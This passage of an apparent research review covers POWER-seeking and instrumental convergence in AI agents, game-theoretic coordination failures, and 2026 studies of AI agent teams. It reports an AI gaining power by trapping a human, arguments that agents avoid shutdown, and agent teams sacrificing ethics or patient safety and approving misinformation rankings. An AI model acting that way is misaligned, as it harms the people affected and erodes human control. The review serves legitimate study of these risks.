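With this way of mixing, each state's POWER is a weighted average of its POWER in the two pure cases. Suppose that moving the AI to the centre raises the human's POWER by 0.08 when rewards are identical and lowers it by 0.02 when they are unrelated. At p = 0.2, the two effects cancel:

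0.2 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0

The threshold therefore applies when there is a one-in-five chance that the agents' rewards match perfectly. It may not apply to two agents that always agree a little, although their rewards could have the same correlation of 0.2. Harris and Suo acknowledge that the curve depends strongly on how they mixed the rewards.

The result also depends on the AI learning while the human agent's policy stays fixed. Because the human agent never learns to respond to the AI, part of its loss comes from an out-of-date policy and might disappear if it could adapt. Harris and Suo chose this arrangement partly because letting both agents adapt until neither could gain by changing its own policy can lead to several different Nash equilibria, and POWER would differ between them. They regard their model as a guide to the extreme case in which one agent learns far faster than the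 other. It offers little guidance about equally matched agents, or about agents that are unsure what the other will do.

### Larger maps and agents that block each other

The next map was a maze of 31 cells with corridors, junctions and dead ends, which gives 961 joint states. Harris and Suo kept the rewards unrelated and varied two things: how far ahead the agents looked, and whether they could occupy the same cell. For the short-sighted agents γ was 0.1, so a reward two steps away counted for a hundredth of an immediate one. For the far-sighted agents γ was 0.99, and a reward 50 steps away still counted for 61%. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

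| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking moved the short-sighted agents' correlation closer to zero because both agents lost POWER when they stood next to each other. In one position, with the AI in the corridor cell beside the human, the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 once the AI could block its way. Like the two business partners who both feared bankruptcy, the agents now disliked the same situation, which raised their correlation without making either better off.

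Blocking had the opposite effect on the far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's was very low there. This option began to matter fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. Trapping the human would have required the AI to stay at the mouth of the corridor and give up its own freedom. Harris reports that the AI had more POWER when it kept its options open than when it shut the human in, so the benefit came from being able to trap the human.

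In the maze, the far-sighted agents' POWER was less opposed than the short-sighted agents' without blocking, and there was no difference with blocking. These results give little support to the idea that far-sighted agents compete for a few central cells. Harris thought experiments with a single agent hinted at such competition, because looking further ahead concentrated POWER in those cells. Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments, of which these are a few, and present them as proof that such effects can occur, without claiming to know how common they are.

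### POWER when the payoffs add up to a constant

POWER is provably scarce in constant-sum games. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, defined a player's POWER as the highest payoff the player could expect by changing only their own strategy, averaged over the goals the player might have. In a constant-sum game, the players' total POWER is then at least the constant, and equals it exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium.

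Matching pennies shows why. Suppose both players always show heads, so Row wins a coin from Column. Row already gets the highest possible payoff, 1, and Column could switch to tails and win 1 instead of losing 1. Each player's POWER is therefore 1, and the total is 2, although the payoffs always add up to 0. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can gain by changing, and the total POWER is 0. The proof is similar. Each player's POWER is at least the payoff that player gets, and those payoffs add up to the constant, so total POWER is at least the constant. It equals the constant only if no player has a better reply.

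Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players become more skilled. Two beginners at chess may both have the power to win, because each leaves openings for the other, but two perfect players can't both have it. This fits the idea that agents start to compete for resources once they become capable enough.

However, the theorem's conclusion that the players are opposed follows from its assumption that their payoffs are. In any game, a player's POWER at an equilibrium equals their payoff there, so total POWER is the same at every equilibrium only if the total payoff is. In the stag hunt, total POWER is 8 at the equilibrium where both hunt stag and 6 where both hunt hare, and both hunters have more POWER when they hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, total POWER is 10 when both cooperate, since each could get 5 by defecting, and 2 at the equilibrium, where both defect.

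Stavrianos suspected that when players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the maximum POWER each could have. This can't be true at every equilibrium. Two friends might get 2 each if they meet at a café, 1 each if they meet in the park, and nothing otherwise. If both are in the park, neither can get more than 1 by moving alone, so their total POWER is 2, whereas at the café it would be 4.

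Turner and Stavrianos hoped to find a formula connecting the players' degree of alignment to the scarcity of POWER in the games in between. Their follow-up work produced the score that compares each player's best payoff with the best total, but it did not produce the formula. They could not settle which measure of alignment the formula should use.

### Scarcity in experiments with learning agents

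*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known experiment on scarcity and conflict, in which pairs of artificial agents were trained to gather apples on a grid. An apple gave a reward of 1 and grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. A hit did not directly change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself.

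After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. With plentiful apples or short removals, they learned more peaceful policies. These differences mostly appeared early and lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

The supply of apples affects whether an agent gains by removing its rival. Suppose an agent can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If 40 grow in that time, both agents can pick 20, and removing the rival gains nothing. If only 10 grow and the agents share them equally, removing the rival raises an agent's harvest from 5 to 10. Firing takes time, but an agent with few apples to pick has time to spare.

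What agents have to do to obtain a resource matters as well as how scarce it is. In a second game, two wolves chased prey, and when one caught it, every wolf within a certain distance got a reward. Raising the reward for joint captures, or widening the distance, led to more captures with both wolves present. Yet when Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones in the first game, and cooperative policies against uncooperative ones in the second, most of the payoff tables in both games were prisoner's dilemmas. These two-by-two tables alone would not show whether agents take a resource from each other or obtain it together.

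Researchers still use the apple game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, includes a version for work with language models, in which apples grow back every 25 steps. The paper describes the same dilemma, since attacking a rival can secure more apples but wastes time and lowers the total harvest.

Results from experiments with agents built on language models are less consistent. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the odds that a trading agent would send a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its stock was in the lowest quarter for that run (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If an agent otherwise sent such messages 10% of the time, this would raise the figure to about 15%. But the result depended on which AI model judged the messages. The ratio was 1.36 and 1.31 with two other judges, and 1.10 with a stricter set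 of labels from three judges, and none of these was clearly different from no effect. The messages would be a sign of conflict only if the agents misstated facts to obtain goods, and they may instead have stopped checking facts when they were busy.

*The Energy Society* (2026) cut the number of jobs offered to five agents from 12 to 6 per round. Two of the agents then took on more hard jobs and handled them better. They also used less energy deciding what to do, perhaps because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to find. A cut in supply can therefore leave some agents better off, at least when searching the original supply took effort.

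Agents also differ in how they respond to plenty. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents based on several models into a simulated landscape with patches of energy. Once they had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in their patches, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Agents differed too in how much they shared and attacked, so the amount of energy available was not enough to predict whether they would come into conflict.

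More capable agents don't necessarily share a limited resource better. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), each agent repeatedly decides whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. Whether greater sophistication helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Analysts can often find out this ratio before the agents start work, when nobody yet knows how they will behave.

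### The boys at Robbers Cave

A famous study of children seems to show that changing people's tasks can turn opposition into cooperation. In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, kept the groups apart for about a week, and then announced a tournament with medals and pocket knives for the winners and nothing for the losers. The groups, who called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

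Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not end the hostility. The researchers then set problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys had to find a fault in the camp's water supply, pool their money to hire a film and pull a truck that had apparently broken down. Before these tasks, about 6% of the friends the Rattlers named were Eagles, and afterwards 36% were. The share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from about 8% to 23%.

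The tournament made the groups' interests in the prizes constant-sum, and the later tasks gave them common interests. Water was also scarce, but the shortage brought the boys together because supplying one group did not leave less for the other, and both groups were needed to restore the supply. As with the wolves and the apples, the way agents can obtain a scarce thing matters as much as its scarcity.

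Critics have raised serious doubts about the Robbers Cave study. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes an earlier camp that Sherif ran in 1953, where the boys had made friends before the researchers divided them. The staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings to provoke a fight, but the boys worked out who was to blame, and Sherif stopped the experiment. Perry argues that the staff at Robbers Cave also encouraged hostility. In the 1970s, the psychologist Michael Billig objected that Robbers Cave had a third group, the adults, who controlled everything the two groups of boys did.

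The design also lacked a comparison camp in which hostile groups were left without joint tasks, so some of the new friendships might have formed with time anyway. People can also favour their own side without competing for prizes. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues found that schoolboys gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were almost meaningless and had nothing to compete for. The camps are still reasonable evidence that tasks can change how groups relate, but the failed camp of 1953 shows that a contest for prizes doesn't reliably turn friends into enemies.

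### What abundance changes

Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that plenty might reconcile agents that shortages can set against each other. If the agents' utility is logarithmic in resources, however, growth gives them more to lose but doesn't change how much they would gain by successfully seizing a larger share.

Drexler concedes this point in a footnote and argues that logarithmic utility is unrealistic over such a range. Somebody living on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million a year instead of $100 million. To represent this, we need a utility function that flattens faster. Suppose two states' utility is −100 divided by the units they hold:

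| Total resources | Utility from half | Utility from 90% | Gain from the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | −1.11 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | −0.011 | 0.009 |

The gain from seizing the larger share is now a hundred times smaller, while growth is worth 1.98 to a state that keeps its half. The argument works well under this assumption.

The growth must also come soon enough to affect a single decision. Drexler contrasts his scenario with ordinary growth of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, resources would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, and in any one year the parties would be dividing a nearly fixed amount. The parties must also expect the growth before they decide whether to fight.

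Abundance reduces conflict much less among agents that value every unit equally, because they have more to fight over as the total grows. The same is true of agents that care about rank, because only one can come first, however much there is. Two states that care only about which holds more have completely opposed interests at any level of wealth.

Most real goals probably combine wanting more with wanting to rank above others. Suppose each state in the table also gains half the difference between its share of the total and the other's. Moving from an equal split to 90% against 10% then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, whatever the total. With 100 units, a state that seizes the larger share gains 0.89 + 0.4 = 1.29, about a third of it from rank. With 10,000 units, it gains 0.41, almost all of it from rank. Growth reduces the amount at stake, but an increasing part of that amount comes from rank, which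 one state can gain only if the other loses it.

Drexler accepts that status can limit the alignment of goals, and calls the desire for power over others "problematic". But he argues that great inequality would at least become compatible with high living standards for everyone, and that information, which many can use at once, is likely to matter more. He also says that states could defend themselves securely even if others held far more resources, but leaves the argument for another occasion. This claim is important because a state that fears attack has a reason to want more resources than its neighbour, even if it does not care about status.

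### Whether agents pursue what would be useful to them

POWER measures what would help an agent with many possible goals, but this doesn't establish that real agents will pursue it, let alone at others' expense. Turner and colleagues tried to support that further conclusion without assuming any particular goal. They take a goal and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose a far-sighted agent can enter a room with one state or a room with two, and can then stay in whichever state it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and four of these put the 3 in the larger room. They prove that, under certain conditions, when one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set is the better choice under at least as many shuffles as the smaller. Being switched off usually counts as a room with one state, so under most shuffles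 the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using such results to predict that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

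His most effective objection is about the counting. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With 100 such states and a two-state room outside, the agent's favourite state would be in Dreamland for 98% of shuffled goals. Either developers could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same, and the number of states would be little help in predicting what it will do. The same objection applies to the grid experiments, because Harris and Suo gave every joint state an independent random reward. Splitting one outcome into many changes the count of goals, just as listing a park's two gates separately changes a correlation.

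Thorstad also argues that an agent could not easily have had the shuffled goals. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and most shuffles of that person's values favour a crime. But the person isn't decent by luck, because upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, as training does for AI systems. As evidence that AI systems can learn sensible values, he reports that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weaker support, since a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when completing a task.

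Turner has also become critical of some of this work. In a May 2023 note on his post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that rewards in training shape an AI system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goals, and that real systems don't follow optimal policies.

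Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the thesis. He defines power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the first. The agent is practically certain to do so if the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might. These results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but not that rewards arrive step by step.

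Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then power may not rank them at all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. Compare an agent that is easy to please, for which three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, with an agent that is hard to please, for which one is worth 1 and three are worth 0:

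| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please** | 1 | 0.83 |
| **Hard to please** | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent prefers the power to avoid the worst outcome, while the second prefers the power to obtain the best. Tarsney proves that when we know almost nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices. He thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants. In a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

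Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney explicitly declines to defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and Thorstad accepts that most people pursue some money and power. Thorstad's objections are strong against a prediction of catastrophe based only on counting goals, but they do much less to rule out ordinary rivalry, which requires only that two agents use the same limited resource. The agents in the apple game learned to attack each other although nobody rewarded them for attacking, and the five agents on the server could overload it without wanting power.

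Even an agent that seeks power doesn't have to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but leaves open exactly when one agent's gain requires another's loss.

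## Why agents with nearly the same goals can fail to coordinate

Agents can do badly together even when they want almost the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, an airline loses two identical suitcases. It asks each owner, in a separate room, to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. It then pays both travellers the lower claim, plus 2 for the one who made it and minus 2 for the other. If the claims match, both get what they claimed. Some of the possible results, with Row's payoff first:

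| | Column claims 100 | Column claims 99 | Column claims 98 | Column claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row claims 100** | 100, 100 | 97, 101 | 96, 100 | 0, 4 |
| **Row claims 99** | 101, 97 | 99, 99 | 96, 100 | 0, 4 |
| **Row claims 98** | 100, 96 | 100, 96 | 98, 98 | 0, 4 |
| **Row claims 2** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4. Over all 9,801 outcomes, the correlation between their payoffs is 0.99, and collective alignment (how close each agent's preferences come to the group's overall welfare) is 0.92. Yet the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

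### Why the claims unravel

Suppose both travellers plan to claim 100. Either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead, because the claim falls by 1 but earns a bonus of 2. The other traveller would then get 97, and could get 100 by claiming 98. The same reasoning applies to every equal pair of claims above 2, so none of them is an equilibrium. Unequal claims aren't an equilibrium either, because the higher claimant could gain 2 by matching the lower claim. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, since neither can go lower and a traveller who alone claims more gets nothing.

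Holt (2005) reaches the same result another way in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. A claim of 100 is never a traveller's best choice, whatever they expect the other to claim. If both know this, the highest claim either can expect is 99. But 99 is the best reply only to 100, so 99 is ruled out too. After 98 such steps, the only claim left is 2.

Each step requires a traveller to trust the other's reasoning a little further, and a traveller who expects the other to stop reasoning early has no reason to claim 2. Against a claim of 100, for example, claiming 2 earns 4 and claiming 99 earns 101. As Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* explains, the full game has no dominant choice. But if the only possible claims are 2 and 3, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which 2 is better whatever the other traveller claims.

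### What people claim

Capra, Goeree and colleagues tested the game with real money in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999). Holt, one of the researchers, describes the design in his textbook. Each session had about 10 to 12 participants, who were randomly paired in each of ten rounds and made claims between 80 cents and $2. The researchers varied the amount that the lower claimant gained and the higher claimant lost. The equilibrium is 80 cents for every amount they tried, because claiming a cent less than a partner earns more than matching them when the reward is more than a cent.

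| Reward and penalty | Correlation between payoffs | Average claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.94 | About $1.80 at first, then slightly higher |
| 10 cents | 0.78 | About $1.80 at first, then slightly higher |
| 20 cents | 0.34 | Between $1.00 and $1.50 |
| 25 cents | 0.14 | Between $1.00 and $1.50 |
| 50 cents | −0.51 | Fell towards 80 cents |
| 80 cents | −0.77 | About $1.20 at first, then close to 80 cents |

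The correlations give every pair of claims equal weight. They fall as the penalty rises, because the part of the payoffs on which the players disagree gets larger. Equilibrium theory predicts no difference between the six versions, but people made high claims when their payoffs mostly rose and fell together and low claims when they didn't. In this experiment, the correlation therefore predicted behaviour better than the equilibrium did.

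Holt's explanation is that people make mistakes more often when mistakes cost them little, which doesn't involve alignment. With a 5-cent penalty, a player loses little by claiming too much. The resulting spread of claims also makes it hard to know which claim to undercut. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed each player's penalty separately and found that a player's own penalty accounted for the whole effect of raising both. This fits an explanation based on the cost of one's own mistakes.

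Playing the equilibrium can reduce a player's earnings when others don't play it. In a classroom session with a 10-cent penalty, one team opened with a claim of 80 cents and earned 90 cents. It then raised its claims and earned $1.08 and $1.06 in the next two rounds. In Holt's online version, visitors played against claims that law students had made, which averaged around $1.80. A Nobel-winning economist who kept his claims near $1.30 earned about 25% less than the student who had faced the same opponents.

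Whether low claims count as a failure depends on whose payoffs the analyst includes. Holt compares the game to price competition between two firms selling the same product, where the cheaper firm attracts the shoppers who compare prices. Undercutting hurts the firms but helps their customers, just as low claims help the airline.

### How much welfare near-agreement can lose

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood prove in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that as the number of possible claims in the traveller's dilemma grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost at the only equilibrium both approach 1. They measure the loss as a fraction of the range from everybody's worst payoff to everybody's best. With claims up to 100, collective alignment is 0.92. Each traveller gets 2 instead of 100, and payoffs range from 0 to 101, so the loss is 98/101, or 97%. With claims up to 1,000,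 collective alignment is 0.99 and the loss is 99.7%.

Both figures can be high because they depend on different comparisons. Collective alignment averages over all the outcomes, and the amount both travellers receive usually varies far more between outcomes than the 4 that separates their payoffs. But each traveller controls only one claim. Near a shared high claim, lowering it by 1 earns a bonus larger than the 1 given up, so the small conflict over the bonus determines each step.

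Small mistakes can do as much damage as small disagreements. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood prove that for any level of individual error, however slight, some game has an ideal equilibrium but allows agents with that level of error to end up close to the worst result. The following game illustrates the point for an error of 10%:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
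| **Row plays A** | 100, 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A is always the best choice, and two perfect players get 100 each. But if Column plays B, Row gets 1 from A, 0.9 from B or 0 from C. B gives Row 90% of the best available payoff, and the same is true for Column when Row plays B. Two players who each fall only 10% short of their best reply can therefore end up with 0.9 each instead of 100. Many games are less sensitive to small mistakes. The loss is limited if every outcome that slightly imperfect players might settle on is close to a true equilibrium.

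The main theorem puts an upper limit on the welfare that people (the principals) can lose when agents act for them:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × the sum of m × (1 − IA) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

The loss is the difference between the highest average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get. The terms on the right are:

- **Agents with the wrong goals:** 1 − IA is how far an agent's preferences are from its principal's. The formula multiplies it by m, the strength of the principal's preferences, and adds up the results for all n pairs. K converts a typical difference between two utility functions into the largest difference they could have in any single outcome.
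- **Individual mistakes:** w₀ is the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and wₑ is the worst they might get with the mistakes they do make.
- **Poor cooperation:** w* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach. CC, their collective capability, is the share of the gap between w₀ and w* that they manage to close, so 1 − CC is the share they lose.
- **Conversion:** r converts the agents' units of utility into the principals'.
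- **Unequal conversion:** R allows for agents whose units convert at different rates, so that a trade-off that looks good for the agents may be bad for their principals. It can be set to zero if all the rates are equal or all the agents have identical preferences.

Suppose each traveller in the traveller's dilemma sends an agent whose preferences exactly match their own and whose judgement is perfect. Every term in the limit on the travellers' loss is then zero except the one for poor cooperation. That leaves a limit of (1 − CC) × (100 − 2), where CC measures how well the agents cooperate. The limit is 98 for agents that can't cooperate at all and 49 for agents that close half the gap. Better-aligned or cleverer agents wouldn't help, because the whole loss comes from the agents' inability to hold each other to a high claim.

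Collective alignment limits the gap between the best average the group can reach and the average if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. In the traveller's dilemma these are 100 and 101, so the gap is 1. The limit is very loose, though. With the root mean square as the measure of size, it would permit a gap of 197, because a very large disagreement about just one of the 9,801 outcomes would barely change the score.

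Sourbut, Hammond and Wood also ran simulations in which they varied one of their four measures (the alignment and capability of individual agents and of the group) and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes and averaged the principals' welfare over the results that agents with those capabilities could reach. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when the other three measures were high.

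The pattern held in further runs with up to 1,000 outcomes and other settings of the fixed measures, but the limits became looser. These results describe typical random games, which are unlikely to contain a long chain of small temptations like the one in the traveller's dilemma, so the simulations give little evidence of how often such chains occur in practice.

### When everyone likes the same outcome best

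The travellers' goals conflict slightly, since each would most like to claim 99 while the other claims 100. In the stag hunt, both hunters like the same outcome best, but they can still end up in the other equilibrium, where both hunt hare. Hunting stag is worth 4 to a hunter if the other does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare is always worth 3. A hunter should therefore hunt stag only if the chance that the other will too is above 75%. Two hunters who each put that chance at 70% will both hunt hare, which will confirm their doubts about each other.

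Larger groups make this problem worse. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had each member of a group choose an effort from 1 to 7. In dollars, each member's payoff was

0.60 + 0.20 × the lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, which is the highest payoff in the game. If everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all members choose it, because no one can gain by changing their effort alone. Working harder than the others costs money and achieves nothing, while working less saves 10 cents per unit but loses 20.

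In seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort anyone chose was never above 4 in the first round, and it was 1 in every group after the third round. When people played in fixed pairs instead, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7. The best outcome was the same for everyone in both cases, so a conflict over which outcome to aim for can't explain the difference.

Even players who mostly trust each other can fail to coordinate in a large group, because success requires all of them to make the same choice. Suppose a player must choose between 7 and 1, and expects each other member to choose 7 with a probability of 90%, independently, and 1 otherwise. Choosing 1 pays $0.70 whatever the others do. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 if anyone doesn't, so it pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, that chance is 90%.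 In a group of 15, it is 0.9^14, or about 23%, so the player does better on average by choosing 1.

Agents can also fail because they behave too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could each request resource A, request resource B or wait. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six members requested A and at least two requested B, so a group whose members all made the same choice could not succeed.

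In one version, all members of a group saw the same number, and in another, each saw a different one. The same 24 numbers appeared equally often in both versions. Members requested A about as often in each, 160 times out of 216 with the same number and 158 with different numbers. But in the second version, the variation within groups let nine of the 24 groups complete every job. The members needed a reason to choose differently from one another, which a shared goal doesn't supply.

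### The price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists often measure losses like these with the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the highest total payoff in the game divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the players lose no total payoff by looking after only themselves.

| Game | Payoff correlation | Best total | Worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
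|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Minimum effort, two players | 0.41 | $2.60 | $1.40 | 1.86 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.99 | 200 | 4 | 50 |

Of these four games, the one with the highest correlation has by far the highest price of anarchy. Correlation is therefore a very poor predictor of how well the players would do in these games, at least if they reach the worst equilibrium. The experiments with small penalties suggest that real travellers often would not reach it.

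Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, it depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If the airline also gave each traveller a voucher worth 100, the price of anarchy in the traveller's dilemma would drop from 50 to 400/204 = 1.96, although the travellers would still lose 98 each. Collective capability avoids this problem by using differences between payoffs. Both measures need the players' payoffs in common units. Both also use the worst equilibrium, so they show a loss even when players with identical preferences merely settle on the wrong equilibrium.

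### Teams of AI agents with a shared goal

Several studies in 2026 compared teams of AI agents with a single agent doing the same work. One of them, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used 12 tasks in which commercial aims clashed with ethical ones. In ten tasks, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst wrote a proposal for a client, and in the other two, a project manager and several coders wrote software. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

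Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent. In one extreme case, a bank asked how to make its consumer loans more profitable. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of their study, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed automatically refinancing loans for customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

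Refusals, which count as perfectly ethical, explain only part of the ethics gap. Leaving them out reduced it from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale for the proposals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

Judging from the transcripts, these failures seem to have two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents that only had to search the web or project revenue rarely considered whether the plan was ethical. Second, agents that did raise concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues then left them off later emails. In one software run, an agent proposed a ranking that favoured misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

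The gap varies with the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for a medical task, but stayed at 0.14 for a news recommender. Teams based on two of OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. Across 90 differently organised consultancies, size and structure mattered little, but ethics scores fell as the share of agents told to ignore ethics rose.

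To find the mechanism, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one coder with a team of a manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. They ran most set-ups about 30 times. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Since 28 patients had sepsis, catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which would cost an average of at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose which target to miss.

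Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on another task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would do.

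Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are slow to help. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. A single agent caught 24 points more cases than a team, but only 4 points more once the researchers took these behaviours into account, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. On the news task, the link was weaker and appeared consistently for only one model.

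The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a coder whose job was to make sure the whole system met them. Appointing the coder led to more testing and more fixes, while the written statement hardly affected either and probably made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work. Neither asking agents to review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

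No agent in this study had a goal opposed to another's, and all nine used the same model. The division of responsibility failed. But this is a coordination failure in a looser sense than in the stag hunt, where both hunters would prefer another outcome. A team that missed more sepsis cases also saved money, so its result was worse only if one accepts the single agent's balance between safety and cost. The same qualification applies to the consultancies, which coordinated well enough to serve their clients' commercial aims better than a single agent did.

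### One agent for each user

Goals do differ when each person sends a separate agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of this kind with a single agent that served everybody. They used 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something limited, and usually ran each set-up 20 times. The results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of the best possible, were:

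| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, a group shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

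Conflict between the users can't fully explain these gaps, because the single agent faced the same requests and limits. But the single agent also had everyone's information in one place and served everyone's interests, while each team member worked for one user. The remedies that worked help to separate these two explanations.

In the shared orders, the main problem was communication. The special request was sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of cases, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47–67%. Agents that had received the request by then honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that hadn't. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it. The rule didn't change whom any agent worked for,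 so these were failures of coordination.

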